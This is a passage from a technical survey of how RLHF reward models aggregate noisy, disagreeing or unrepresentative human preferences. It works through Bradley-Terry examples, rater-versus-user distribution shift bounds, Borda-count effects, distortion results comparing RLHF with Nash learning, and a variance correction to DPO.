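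Noisy preference data can also affect a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random in some of the training data. Swapping 10% of them reduced a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although swapping about 16% halved the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. Both can happen under the Bradley-Terry model. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 16% of the records are swapped, the observed share falls to 77% and the fitted reward difference drops from 2.2 to 1.2. The preferred answer still scores higher, so the prediction remains correct.

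Wu also tested how attached people are to their choices. Fifty participants compared answers and then explained their decisions, but in four trials per person the page displayed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. These results suggest that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference. They do not show that the original choices were random, since people could have had a reason and forgotten it, or trusted what the page showed.

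Raters may sometimes have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same material more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people little to have a view about. They call the second a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot, perhaps seeing the answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. Raters can report having no preference only if the form lets them. In HUMAINE, which allowed ties, people declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. A form without that option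 would have recorded all of these as preferences.

### When inconsistent raters lean one way

Removing inconsistent raters can shift the average rating in a particular direction, which wouldn't happen if their inconsistency were only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a shift in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They measured how differently each person scored prompts with similar meanings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

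The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes, so the consistent difference between the two halves is the more important finding. Part of that difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone with more moderate views can easily give two similar prompts scores 20 points apart. If so, the filter removes people partly for being lenient. The researchers also judged that in four of the seven pairs of similar prompts, one prompt deserved a higher harm score, so some apparent inconsistency was good judgment. They say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

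They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistently raters answered. The group differences in other studies are therefore unlikely to appear only because some groups answer more carelessly. It also means developers cannot avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting a different kind of person.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use invented figures to illustrate their hypothesis that working conditions can also shift ratings in one direction. If strain affects 20% of ratings and makes the rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular kind of answer, overall support for that kind rises by 3 points. Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide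 about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. They expect the effect to be strong for prompts about grief or loneliness and weak for factual questions. They propose checking whether choices drift during a work session, whether many raters change at the same time, and whether those changes follow exposure to distressing material. Their planned pilot would score an open model's answers to 200 prompts at three stages of training. This would test whether they can measure the predicted style reliably, but it could not show that strain causes the style because it involves no raters. Showing that would require companies' internal records or a controlled experiment. Testing a reward model against further ratings from the same workforce would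 not reveal the bias, because the test ratings would share it.

### Noise and disagreement need different remedies

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, people could choose answer A three-quarters of the time because they all mildly prefer it, or because three-quarters of them firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other answer. If everyone mildly prefers A, the choices against it are noise, and giving everyone A is the right decision. If people are split, a quarter of users will get an answer they don't want unless the model can give different people different answers.

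Researchers can distinguish a mild shared preference from a firm split by asking the same people again. If each person favors the same answer and picks it 75% of the time, they repeat their choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whereas people who are firmly split always repeat theirs.

A developer who mistakes disagreement among raters for noise may remove the dissenters, for example with a filter meant to catch careless votes. The opposite mistake may lead a developer to try to personalise answers using choices that people would not make again.

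Asking raters the same question again does not reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree, even if they would want the same answer for themselves. In that case the developer needs clearer instructions, because more raters or a personalised model would not help. Raters could also be consistent because their working conditions push them all in one direction, so detecting that bias requires asking them again under different conditions.

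Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest even a small set of repeats could be informative. Annotators for the most widely used preference datasets rarely answer the same question twice, so outsiders can't tell how much of their disagreement is real.

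## What does empirical risk minimisation learn when raters and users differ?

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, one detailed and one short. People in group A choose the detailed answer 70% of the time, and people in group B choose it 30% of the time. Group A supplies 80% of the raters but only 40% of the users. The overall shares choosing the detailed answer are

- raters: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
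- users: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share s corresponds to a reward difference of ln(s / (1 − s)). The raters' choices therefore give the detailed answer a reward 0.49 higher than the alternative's, while the users' choices would give it a reward 0.16 lower. The sign changes even though each group's preferences are the same among raters as among users.

A pooled reward model trained on these raters learns the difference of +0.49, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and β is 0.1, an illustrative value, the trained model writes the detailed answer 99% of the time at the ideal optimum. It would have done so 17% of the time if the reward model had been trained on comparisons from the users.

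The developer may not notice anything wrong, because the reward model's average loss on fresh comparisons from the same raters is 0.66, which is better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Its average loss on the users' choices is 0.74, worse than a coin toss.

### Convergence to the raters' average

Theoretical work on Bradley-Terry training often assumes that every answer has a true reward, which the training then recovers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and start from whatever distribution the records come from. They show that the expected loss splits into two parts:

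expected loss = constant + average of KL(actual share ‖ predicted share)

The average weights each pair of answers by how often the data compare it. The constant is the same for every reward model. The divergence is zero when the predicted share equals the actual one, so if any reward model can reproduce the share of choices for every pair, the best one does. With enough comparisons from the raters above, the prediction settles at 62%, and the users' 46% does not affect it because it does not appear in the formula.

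Sometimes no set of rewards fits all the shares, even when each group on its own fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. This happens in the example if there is also an answer of medium length. Group A prefers detailed to medium 70% of the time and medium to short 70% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means it prefers detailed to short 84% of the time. Group B has the opposite preferences. Among the raters, the three shares come to 62%, 62% and 71%, but rewards that fit the first two imply 73% for the last. This discrepancy is small and does not depend on the users. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. The learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to show as well as on who judged them.

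A pooled reward model takes the prompt as input, and the prompt can be evidence of which group its writer belongs to. Suppose people in group B are nine times as likely as people in group A to ask a certain question, and raters judge answers to their own questions. Most raters who ask it then belong to group B, although group B is a minority of raters overall. Raters who ask the question choose the detailed answer 42% of the time, and users who ask it do so 33% of the time, so the reward model ranks the short answer first, as users would. This no longer holds when contractors judge strangers' prompts. A question typical of group B then goes to a rater from group A four times in five, and the reward model learns a 62% preference for the detailed answer on that question too.

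### More comparisons, more confidence

Collecting more data from the same raters makes the result worse in one respect, because it reduces the chance of getting the right answer by accident. If the developer asks each rater for one comparison and keeps the answer that most of them choose, there is a 28% chance that a majority of five raters will choose the short answer, which users favour. The chance falls to 11% with 25 raters and to below 1% with 101.

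Statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox, which Meng (2018) sums up in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found it in surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. One survey recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, which recruited by post and gave tablets to members without internet access, was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

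Bradley and colleagues express such errors as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate on average. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was less than 10. In the two-group example, even an unlimited number of raters gives an estimate 16 percentage points from the users' true share, which is about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen users. Researchers could detect the survey errors by checking the estimates against official vaccination records, but developers have no such record of what their users prefer.

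The same research gives an exact formula for the error when the people who respond are a subset of the target population, as when a company asks its own users to vote:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, and ρ is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion. Even a tiny ρ can cause a substantial error. In the earlier example of enthusiasts who voted four times as often as other users, 64% of votes went to an answer that 55% of users preferred. If each user receives one request, a correlation of only 0.03 produces that nine-point error. The votes are then about as accurate as a random sample of 31 users, whether the company has a million users or a billion.

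### How far apart the two losses can be

A developer who knows how the raters and users differ can limit the damage in advance. Let p(h) and q(h) be the shares of people of kind h among raters and users, and let ℓ(h) be the reward model's expected loss on the choices of such a person. Then

L_Q − L_P = Σ (q(h) − p(h)) × ℓ(h)

If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the loss is 1 for every kind of person who is more common among users and 0 for everyone else. It then equals the combined excess share of the kinds that are more common among users. This quantity is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P, Q) for short. The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives the limit in the other direction, so

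|L_Q − L_P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) prove a general version in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If a loss lies between 0 and M, its average can differ between raters and users by at most M times the distance between the two populations. In the two-group example, group B makes up 60% of users and 20% of raters, so the distance is 0.4.

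The true difference in loss is smaller than the limit of 0.4. The loss here is 1 when the reward model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. The reward model always ranks the detailed answer first, so it is wrong 30% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B. Its error rate is therefore 38% among raters and 54% among users, a difference of 0.16. The difference would reach 0.4 if the reward model were always right about group A and always wrong about group B. In general, the difference is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the largest difference in loss between two kinds of people. For the left-handed raters imagined earlier, the distance would be 0.9 if 90% of users were right-handed, but the reward model's error rate would be the same among raters and users if it did equally well for left-handed and right-handed people.

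The inequality is more useful for lopsided choices than for close ones. It applies to shares of people as well as to losses, so at a distance of 0.4 the users' share can be at most 40 percentage points below the raters'. If 95% of raters prefer an answer, at least 55% of users do too, so the developer has correctly identified the majority's preference. If 62% of raters prefer it, the users' share could be as low as 22%, so the developer can't be sure that most users agree.

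The logistic loss has no upper limit. A reward model that gives the detailed answer a 99% chance of being chosen has a loss of 4.6 whenever someone picks the short one, and the loss grows as the model becomes more confident. The inequality therefore requires a capped loss or a simple count of errors.

### The assumption that people stay the same

The derivation uses a single ℓ(h) for raters and users, so it assumes that a given kind of person brings the same prompts and has the same preferences in both roles, and that only the proportions of each kind differ. This strong assumption would fail if working conditions shift raters' judgments, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. Suppose people in group A choose the detailed answer 70% of the time as raters but only 60% of the time as users. Users' overall share for the detailed answer then falls from 46% to 42%, and comparing the two groups'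 sizes would not reveal the extra four points.

Computer scientists who study domain adaptation, in which a model learns from one source of data and works on another, have an inequality with a separate term for such changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show that

target error ≤ source error + distance between the inputs + difference in labelling

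The bound uses a distance equal to twice the total variation, so it is looser than necessary. The last term measures how differently the two populations label the same input, and it is zero if their preferences are the same.

In the two-group example, what the developer has recorded determines which term contains the gap. If the data include each person's group, the labelling term is zero and the distance is 0.8. The limit on the users' error rate is then 0.38 + 0.8 = 1.18, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. If the data omit the group and both groups ask the same questions, their inputs are identical, so the distance is zero. The labelling term is then 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16, which gives a limit of 0.38 + 0.16 = 0.54. This equals the users' error rate, but the developer would need the users' choices to calculate it.

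*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) repeats two objections that Ben-David and colleagues raised to inequalities of this type. The first is that nobody can reliably estimate the total variation distance from a finite sample when the distributions are arbitrary. With two groups, a developer only has to count the people in each, but combining age, country, language, occupation and taste soon produces more kinds of people than there are raters. The second is that the distance ignores which models the developer is considering, so it includes differences that none of them could detect.

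To deal with both problems, Ben-David and colleagues replace the total variation with a distance that a developer can estimate by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. A company could try this on raters' and users' prompts, and if a good classifier cannot distinguish them, the prompts are probably not the problem. However, the improved limit also includes the combined error of the best single model on both populations. In the two-group example this error is 0.38 + 0.54 = 0.92, and the other terms take the limit above 1 again. Ben-David and colleagues had in mind tasks on which people largely agree, such as filtering spam and labelling parts of speech, and their method offers much less where people want different things.

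Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also separate the change in inputs from the change in how people respond to them. They note that unlabelled data from the target population can measure the change in inputs, but that the change in responses is unknowable without further assumptions. A developer can therefore know in detail who the users are and what they ask, and still not know whether they judge answers as the raters do. To find out, the developer needs data that includes some of the users' own choices.

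Theories of RLHF do not necessarily cover differences between raters and users. For example, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses shift in the model's own answers, but its error bound has no term for who provides the comparisons.

### The error from having too few raters

The inequalities so far compare expected losses, as if the developer had unlimited data from P. Barreto and colleagues ask how far the average loss on a real dataset can be from its expected value when each rater supplies several comparisons. They begin by writing out what a pooled reward model estimates, in their Equation 2:

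Pr(y preferred to y′ given prompt x) = average over people H of Pr(y preferred to y′ given x and H)

The raters' 62% is an average of this kind, but Barreto and colleagues require the people averaged in the equation to represent the target users, and these raters don't.

Their Proposition 1 then concerns m raters who each judge n comparisons. For any one reward model r, with probability at least 1 − δ,

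|L_P(r) − L̂(r)| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

A developer who wants more confidence chooses a smaller δ, which makes g larger and the limit looser. The within-person variance W measures how much a person's loss varies between comparisons, averaged over people. The between-person variance B measures how much people's average losses differ, and is large when the reward model predicts some people's choices well and others' badly. The proposition requires a loss between 0 and 1, so Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the logistic loss.

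Comparisons from the same rater are not independent, because they all reflect that person's tastes. Barreto and colleagues therefore treat each rater's average loss as a single observation, which gives m independent observations. Each has variance W/n + B, because averaging over n comparisons reduces the variation within a rater but not the differences between raters. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, then gives the limit.

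An example shows how much the number of raters matters. It assumes 10,000 comparisons in total, 95% confidence, a within-person variance of 0.04 and a between-person variance of 0.01.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Even with unlimited judgements from the same 100 raters, the limit would fall only from 0.043 to 0.042. The term W/n would shrink to zero, but B would remain, because knowing exactly how 100 people judge still leaves some uncertainty about how everyone else does.

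Part of that 0.042 comes from the method of proof. If people did not differ (B = 0), unlimited comparisons from 100 raters would leave no error, yet the formula would still give 0.025. With B at 0.01, the usual normal approximation puts the error that remains after unlimited comparisons at about 0.02 with 95% confidence, roughly half what the proposition suggests.

Proposition 1 also applies only to a reward model that the developer chose before seeing the data, whereas training picks whichever model fits the data best, even if the fit is partly luck. Proposition 2 allows for this by replacing g with ln(2K/δ), where K is the number of reward models that differ noticeably in their losses, and by doubling the result. With a million such models and the same variances, the trained reward model's expected loss could exceed the best possible by about 0.28 with 100 raters and 0.03 with 10,000, plus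 a small allowance for treating similar models as one. Neural networks can represent far more than a million reward models, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating the size of the error. Barreto and colleagues also derive a version for logistic regression. Its extra terms shrink as the number of raters grows, but extra comparisons from the same raters do not affect them.

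### Many raters or many comparisons from each

For a fixed budget of k = m × n comparisons, the variance of the average loss is

(W/n + B) / m = W/k + B/m

The budget alone determines the first term, and only recruiting more people reduces the second. The limit is therefore lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater. Barreto and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible. Each new rater needs recruiting and instructing, and a single comparison per person would rule out Cai and Li's filter for careless voters and the repeated questions that separate noise from disagreement.

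Proposition 1 assumes that all raters contribute equally, but in real datasets they may not. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data. If 100 others supplied the rest, as in the earlier illustration, differences between these 120 raters would cause as much error as differences between 31 equal contributors. The proposition also assumes that raters are independent, so the shared working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe would reduce the effective number of raters further.

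The same problem arises in model evaluation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, producing 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis, which treats these three people as the only ones of interest, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. An analysis that treats them as a sample of Bangla speakers found none. Dropping each rater in turn changed the winning model in two of the three cases.

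Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that three raters could not rank the models reliably, however many sentences they rated, because they disagreed about which models were better. More sentences would only measure that disagreement more precisely. With the same 290 sentences, 27 raters would reach the conventional standard for reliability. Even 27 may be too few, because the raters disagreed about the models more than the models' average scores differed. The data are therefore consistent with there being no general preference between the models.

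*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger datasets. It uses simulations to study how to divide a budget between raters and items when testing for a difference between models. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one measure once the analysis accounted for how each person rates across items. An analysis that treats every rating as if it came from a different person overstates how informative a small panel is.

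### Too few raters and the wrong raters

None of these results about numbers of raters helps if the raters come from the wrong population. Barreto and colleagues use one distribution of people throughout, so the raters in Proposition 1 are a random sample of the people whom the reward model is meant to serve. (They did simulate a mismatch in a separate experiment, and accuracy fell.) When P and Q differ, the proposition still holds, but for L_P. The users' loss differs from the measured one by

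L_Q − L̂ = (L_Q − L_P) + (L_P − L̂)

The total variation distance bounds the first bracketed term, and Proposition 1 bounds the second. The numbers of raters and comparisons affect only the second term.

In the two-group example, counting errors as before, the within-person variance is 0.21 and the between-person variance among raters is 0.026. With 10,000 raters and one comparison from each, Proposition 1 gives a limit of 0.013. A developer who measures an error rate of 38% can therefore be 95% confident that the rate for the whole rater population is between 36.7% and 39.3%, but the rate for users is 54%.

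A few comparisons from users can be worth more than thousands from raters. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar derive the best way to combine a large sample from one population with a small sample from another when the averages may differ by up to a known amount. Suppose the developer above also has one comparison from each of 100 randomly chosen users, and knows that the two populations' shares differ by up to 16 percentage points. To estimate the users' share, the developer should give the 100 users 91% of the total weight and the 10,000 raters 9%. Empirical risk minimisation instead weights every comparison equally, so adding the 100 users to the training data would move the learned share only from 62% to 61.8%.

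## How much is lost by pooling people, even when the raters match the users?

If a developer draws raters at random from the model's users and collects unlimited comparisons from them, P equals Q and sampling error disappears, so neither the choice of raters nor their number can explain any remaining problem. A flexible enough pooled reward model then predicts the share of users who will choose each answer as well as any pooled model can. But developers want answers that people value, and the share who choose an answer is only a rough guide to that. In the earlier two-group example, asking the users would have shown that 46% of them choose the detailed answer, but not how much those people lose by getting the short one.

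### Fitting one reward is a kind of vote

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data the reward model learns from, such as a rater's personal taste or the criterion the rater had in mind. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines the preferences of people with different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative answer to the same prompt.

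Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that a trained reward model gives higher rewards to answers that win more often, assuming it can assign any score to any answer. Training adjusts an answer's reward until its predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it is compared with, equals its actual win rate. Raising the reward always raises the predicted win rate, so matching a higher actual win rate requires a higher reward.

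The Borda count would put the answers in the right order if everyone had the same tastes, but it can fail when tastes differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of people want summaries of different lengths. The numbers are how much each type values each length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
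|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, type 1 chooses long over medium 95% of the time, while the other two types choose medium 73% of the time. Type 1's preference is three times as strong as that of either other type, but choice rates can't exceed 100%, so the extra strength has little effect on the win rate.

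The margin is tiny, but it still matters after reinforcement learning. If the starting model writes each length equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the trained model writes medium summaries 36% of the time at the optimum. Training on the average values would cut that to 2%. The error grows if the developer collects several votes on each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe as common. With a very large number of votes per pair, medium would win almost every comparison it appeared in.

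Whether medium is the wrong choice depends on the developer's aim. A medium summary gives everyone something, whereas a short or long one leaves two thirds of people with nothing. Shirali and colleagues defend the average on the grounds that Bradley-Terry choices reveal only differences in value. Adding 10 to all of one type's values would change none of that type's choices and leave the averages in the same order, but it could change who counts as worst off. This argument concerns what comparisons can support. It doesn't establish that the average is morally right, and Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

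The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters see. In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. It also gets the highest reward if the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common. At 4%, the first answer gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues also estimated the values behind 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could reorder the options in 306 of them and change the winner in 136. These figures illustrate the sensitivity but don't measure it for RLHF, because they come from survey options rather than chatbot answers.

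Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters, like voters, can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. If types 1 and 2 both claimed that medium summaries were the worst, medium would lose to both alternatives. Short and long would then tie, and each type would get its favourite about half the time, for an average value of 2 instead of 1.

### What comparisons don't reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

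Pr(a person prefers x to y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

This β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. It is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each comparison comes from a randomly drawn user, so P equals Q throughout.

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that one policy for everyone could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always matches the best single policy, and a distortion of 2 means users might get half of the average utility they could have had. In the summary example, pooling achieves 1 and the best single length achieves 1.33. Giving each person their favourite length would achieve 3, but distortion doesn't include that larger loss. The ratio also depends on where zero is set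 on the utility scale. If every summary were worth 4 more to everyone because it was accurate, the ratio in the example would fall from 1.33 to 1.07.

Some distortion is unavoidable, as an example with 100 possible answers to a prompt and a β of 10 shows. One answer has a utility of 1 for about 32% of users, who get nothing from the other 99. The remaining 68% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from any of the others. The special answer has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the rest. The first group nearly always chooses it, and the second group rejects it 73% of the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against one another. The comparisons therefore don't reveal which answer is special, so a training method can only guess, and on average it will get less than a quarter of the achievable utility.

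The cause is the shape of the logistic function. The first group has ten times as much at stake as the second, but its choices are only about twice as far from a 50/50 split. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, the shares would be enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility.

By making the second group's stakes smaller still and adding more answers, Gölz and colleagues show that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

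(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Without a KL limit, they prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this quantity, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
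| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst-case loss from pooling is larger when people choose consistently. Someone who always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is, whereas hesitation suggests that the two answers are close.

A realistic value of β is hard to estimate. In the small study that repeated comparisons after three days, people seemed to pick the answer they really preferred about 80% of the time. If the answers in a typical pair differ by a quarter of the utility scale, which is only a guess, β would be about 5.5 and the unavoidable worst case about 2.8. An actual population could do much better than this.

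### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this lowest possible distortion. It trains a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than a model that scores each answer. It then treats these preferences as a game between two policies, in which the policy whose answer people prefer wins, and looks for a policy that no rival can beat on average. If one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the three, as a good player does in rock-paper-scissors. For long open-ended answers, developers approximate the solution by having a model play against versions of itself.

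The proof that Gölz and colleagues give is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β × (Lu − ℓv), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β

L is the logistic function's slope at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Let u be a person's utility for an answer from the Nash policy and v the same person's utility for an answer from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left side averages at least zero. Averaging the right side over people and answers gives

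0 ≤ L × (average utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (best average utility)

The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, the limit that no method can beat. The square for RLHF arises because its proof uses the inequality twice, once to compare RLHF's chosen answer with the answers that raters saw and once to compare those with the best answer.

A worst-case guarantee doesn't make Nash learning better in every case. In the example above, Nash learning also chooses medium summaries, because medium beats each alternative with 50.3% of the vote. Dividing the example's values by 4 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, with β at 4. The guarantee is then 2.07, and the actual loss of 1.33 is well within it.

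### RLHF with a limit on how far the model can move

The two methods differ more when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. Suppose β is 10 and a prompt has three answers, a, b and c. One user in 1,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The starting model splits its answers between a and b and almost never writes c. The KL limit lets training choose freely between a and b but prevents it from making c likely. The trained model should write a, whose average utility is about 0.1, compared with 0.001 for b.

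If raters compare a and b directly, 73% choose a. But suppose that c appears 2,000 times as often as either of them in the rated answers. For every comparison between a and b, there are 4,000 between c and one of the two. Answer b beats c about 10 times in 10,000, because a few raters like b very much, while a beats c about 6 times in 10,000. The reward model mainly fits these more frequent comparisons with c and scores b above a, so RLHF trains the model to write b. Users get about a hundredth of the utility they could have had.

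Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The distortion can be unbounded if the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases. In the example, Nash learning only considers rivals that obey the same KL limit, so it compares a with b, and a wins.

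### The 2026 reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new paper attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model writes. It also uses a slightly different algorithm, which clips extreme values of the fitted rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

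Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. Oko and colleagues show that, for a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times β. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend such guarantees to overlapping groups of users in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They state that the bound for identical distributions applies when both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the starting model, β is at least 1, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. They also note that this bound grows with β at the same rate as Nash learning's but does not match its exact constant factor. At a β of 10, Nash learning guarantees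 a distortion of at most about 5, while RLHF guarantees at most some fixed multiple of 10.

The theorems conflict much less than the titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues wrote that their exponential example relied on a large difference between the rated answers and the starting model, and they left open what happens when the two match. The reply settles that question and shows how the loss grows with the mismatch. In the three-answer example, B is very large because raters constantly see an answer that the starting model almost never writes. In its plain-language summary, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. That is fair if breaking down means exponential loss, but a loss proportional to β can still be serious. Neither theorem describes a typical population.

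Which result applies depends on how the developer samples answers. The simplest version of RLHF satisfies the reply's main assumption, because it draws both answers from the starting model and then penalises movement away from that model. The assumption fails if the comparisons come from a public dataset of other models' answers, or if one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, as in Cai and Li's method for finding careless users. It can also fail when a developer collects new comparisons on later versions of the model but keeps the original as the reference point. Outsiders can't calculate B for a commercial model without knowing which answers its raters saw and what probability the starting model assigned to them.

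### What knowing the raters adds

All these limits assume anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement in such data by estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They report that this identified hidden context in chatbot data and made the model less vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safety training. But Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine which answer has the highest average reward. Standard estimation methods can't even recover how much rewards vary between people.

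Linking two comparisons to the same person helps distinguish a mild shared preference from a firm split. In the earlier case, where 75% of choices went to one answer, the chance that a random person picks that answer twice is 0.56 if everyone mildly prefers it and 0.75 if people are firmly split. Subtracting 0.75² gives the variance between people's chances of choosing it, which is zero for the mild shared preference and 0.19 for the split. People don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn these joint probabilities from different questions answered by the same person. This requires assuming that a person's two choices are independent once their tastes are fixed.

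Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct Direct Preference Optimization, the shortcut that trains a language model without a separate reward model. The standard method treats the share of people choosing an answer as σ(m), where m is the average difference in reward. The corrected version uses

share ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

where V is the variance of that difference across people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In a simulation with three types of people and 40 possible answers, the standard method favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected one favoured the answers with the highest average reward. The correction is only an approximation, though. Applied to the summary example at the strength the theory suggests, it still puts medium first, because σ″ is zero at an even split and the correction only stretches small departures from one.

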